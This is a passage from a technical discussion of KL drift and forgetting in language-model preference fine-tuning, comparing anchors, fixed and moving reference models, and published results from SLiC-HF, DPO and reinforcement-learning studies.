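All these distances are measured from the distribution that was actually sampled. In SLiC-HF, the temperature and top-k settings had already moved that distribution away from the supervised model. Suppose the tokens outside the top 40 hold 5% of the probability at every step. Cutting them off adds −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats, per token, which comes to 1.5 nats over a 30-token summary. In this case the distance from the cut-off and the distance from selection add, so the best of eight would be 2.7 nats from the supervised model, with more than half of that due to the cut-off. The temperature would also change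 the total. The forward KL would be infinite, because the cut-off gives some of the supervised model's texts zero probability.

The calculation covers only the anchor's target. The ranking loss can push the model past that distance, and with a small λ the model may drift much less.

### Familiar and foreign references

If the supervised model was trained on the human references, anchoring on them pulls the fine-tuned model toward a target close to the supervised model. This should limit drift more than anchoring on the model's own best outputs, where the target is about 1.20 nats from the supervised model, not counting the effect of the sampling settings.

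The order can reverse when the references come from elsewhere. Someone who downloads a released chat model rarely has the data its developers used, and may tune it on answers that other people or models wrote. Suppose the distribution of those answers differs from the model's by 0.5 nats per token. Over 60 tokens, an anchor that made the model fully match that distribution would move it by 30 nats. Choosing the best of the model's own outputs would take about 30 trillion samples per prompt to move it that far.

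The same kind of text can be familiar to a model in one experiment but not in another. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) made each dataset's preferred texts familiar to their Pythia models by fine-tuning on them before preference training. In one set-up with Llama 3, they started from the released chat version and had it write eight answers per prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst.

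### Evidence from forgetting experiments

Studies of forgetting test whether training a model on text it did not write moves it further from its starting point. They compare methods whose entire loss comes from one kind of text, whereas an anchor is one term added to a ranking loss. Their results are therefore better evidence of the direction of an anchor's effect on drift than of its size.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) come closest to the case of the released chat model in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on several datasets, once with the original answers and once with the model's own rewrites. To get a rewrite, they showed the model the question and the original answer and asked for a response in its own words. For mathematics, they kept the original whenever the rewrite reached a different final answer. Most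 of the datasets had about 2,000 examples.

The table gives two scores on tasks unrelated to most of the training. The first is the win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model, and the second is the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests with jailbreak text added. The untuned model scored 66.0 and 88.9, respectively.

| Fine-tuned on | AlpacaEval, original answers | AlpacaEval, rewrites | Safe, original answers | Safe, rewrites |
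|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.4 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 35.5 | 67.7 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 76.5 | 76.1 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca (general requests) | 27.6 | 65.1 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly (general requests) | 22.1 | 61.6 | 26.5 | 72.7 |

People wrote GSM8K's solutions and an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, yet training on either set lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by about 40 points. How unfamiliar the text is to the model therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it. MagiCoder is the exception, since its original answers raised the win rate. Training on rewrites did little harm to task performance, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 29.4% to 34.4% with rewrites, compared with 31.9% with the original solutions. Yang and colleagues also found less forgetting as they replaced more of the dataset with rewrites.

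A rewrite differs from a best decode, however, because the model saw the original answer and no judge ranked several attempts. The content therefore came partly from the dataset, and the wording came from the model. A developer could also anchor on a rewrite, which might keep some of the human writer's knowledge while staying closer to the model's own way of writing.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured drift directly. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six general benchmarks. Some models learned from fixed answers by supervised fine-tuning, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at a given accuracy on the new task.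 The models trained by reinforcement learning lost almost nothing on the general benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks.

Forward KL, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted how much performance the models lost on old tasks. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a toy experiment. In the toy experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and the researchers tested how well it still recognized pictures of clothing. Reverse KL explained 93% of the variation in that experiment, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained 34% to 58%.

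The toy experiment also separated the effect of the training target from that of the algorithm. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the accurate labels closest to the network's initial predictions, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports choosing an anchor's target by how close it is to the starting model, regardless of whether a person or the model wrote it.

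On the chemistry questions, a model fine-tuned only on its own correct answers, sampled afresh as it trained, retained old skills about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. Training with a ranking loss on correct and incorrect answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

The proposed explanation is a short proof that keeping only the correct samples produces the distribution closest to the original, in reverse KL, among all those that are always correct. If the model is right with probability p, the distance is −ln p, so a model that is right half the time has to move only 0.69 nats. The forward KL for the same change is infinite because the incorrect answers drop to zero probability. The proof therefore doesn't fully explain why forward KL was the better predictor.

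### When the model's own samples don't help

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that training on the model's own samples can also cause forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following format instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared three training methods. Two were supervised fine-tuning, using correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or the starting model itself, which wrote five per prompt. The third was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers per prompt and rewards those that do better than the group's average.

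Each table cell gives the average drop in points on the tasks the model did not train on, followed by the forward KL from the starting model.

| Model and training task | Own samples, drawn once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
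| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The model's own samples gave a smaller KL than the larger model's answers in five of the six rows, but a smaller drop in only three. In four rows, the model with the smaller KL had the larger drop. The correlation between KL and drop across all 18 models was 0.52, so KL predicts the drop much less well here than *RL's Razor* suggests. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the mismatch, but it probably doesn't explain why one model dropped 14 points at a KL of 3 nats while another dropped 3 points at 25 nats.

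This result is more worrying for anchors like SLiC-HF's best decodes, which are also drawn once from the starting model. One partial explanation is the size of the training steps. With a learning rate a tenth as large, fine-tuning on the model's own samples caused less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task even with more training.

Drawing new samples at the start of every pass through the data helped more. In tests with the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that achieved with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Frequent resampling had worked poorly in RRHF, probably because RRHF relied on a learned reward model to judge answers, whereas Chen and colleagues kept only answers that a checker found correct.

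### Penalties against a fixed model

According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), preference training almost always measures the KL penalty from the initial supervised model, whereas the original PPO compares the model with its own previous version.

The penalty may do less to prevent forgetting than its popularity suggests. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.05 and with none, and the balance between learning and forgetting was similar except when Llama models trained on IFEval. *RL's Razor* found little forgetting with no penalty. In both studies, the models trained on fresh samples with a reward for correctness. When the reward comes from a learned judge, the penalty is also meant to keep the model away from text that the judge overrates, which these experiments don't test.

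A fixed comparison model also limits how much training can improve the summaries. If a much better summary is very improbable under the supervised model, the penalty for writing it may outweigh the judge's score. Several methods therefore update the comparison model during training.

### Penalties against a moving model

Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for DPO in two ways. A hard update copies the trained model into the comparison model every τ steps. A soft update mixes their parameters after every step:

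new comparison model = α × trained model + (1 − α) × old comparison model.

With Pythia 2.8B, τ = 512 and α between 0.5 and 0.6 worked well. At α = 0.6, the supervised model's share of the comparison model's parameters falls to about 0.0001 after ten steps, so the comparison model is in effect the trained model from a step or two earlier. This limits how fast the trained model moves away from the supervised model, but not how far.

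After a hard update the two models are identical, so the margin m of every pair returns to 0 and its weight to 0.5. Pairs that had almost stopped contributing become active again, including any that the supervised model ranked wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* addresses the problem with these wrongly ranked pairs in a different way. However, drift can accumulate with hard updates. At β = 0.1, four rounds that each reached a margin of 3 would widen the gap between a pair's log-probabilities by 120 nats in total.

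Gorbatovski and colleagues accept the extra drift. They suspect that DPO stops improving once both the preferred and rejected answers start losing probability, because its loss flattens as the margin grows, and that resetting the comparison model restores the curvature training needs to recover. In a small artificial problem, updating the comparison model raised the probability of the preferred outputs and lowered that of outputs outside the data. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they report a win-rate improvement of 8.4% over ordinary DPO, with GPT-4 as judge. They also report better quality than ordinary DPO at the same KL from the supervised model. If that result is reliable, the harm from drift depends on more than KL.

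He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep both comparisons. Their penalty is

β [ α KL(P ‖ P_supervised) + (1 − α) KL(P ‖ P_current) ],

where P_current is the model at the start of the current step. They show that this equals a single KL penalty against a blend of the two models, proportional to P_supervised^α × P_current^(1−α). If the supervised model gives two summaries 0.5 each and the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the blend at α = 0.1 is 0.88 and 0.12. It starts close to the current model and follows it.

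The solution for one step multiplies the blend by exp(A/β), where A is the judge's score minus the average score for that prompt. Repeating the step until the model stops changing gives

P(y | x) ∝ P_supervised(y | x) exp( A / (αβ) ),

provided the scores keep the same scale. This is the solution for an ordinary fixed penalty of weight αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two of the values they tested, the model would end up where a fixed penalty of 0.005 would have taken it, and the second comparison only makes the steps smaller. At α = 0 the formula has no resting point, and the model can drift without limit. That fits what He and colleagues observed when they dropped the supervised model: responses became needlessly long, and 8% lacked an end marker.

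Their training loss resembles a best-decode anchor with refreshed samples. It raises the log-probability of each of the model's new outputs, with weight

( P_supervised / P_current )^α × exp( A/β ),

capped at 20 in their best runs. Instead of picking one winner, the method gives better outputs more weight and discounts those that have become more probable than they were under the supervised model. At α = 0.1, an output that is now 100 times as probable keeps 63% of its weight.

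On Reddit summaries, a Qwen2 model trained this way beat its starting point 98.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GRPO and 78.3% for the SLiC loss with fresh samples, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. With a newer Qwen model and GPT-5.1 as judge, it won 80.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method. He et al. also plot higher rewards at lower KL, but they measure their method's KL from the blend, which changes as the model does, so the plots can't show whether it stayed closer to the supervised model than GRPO did.
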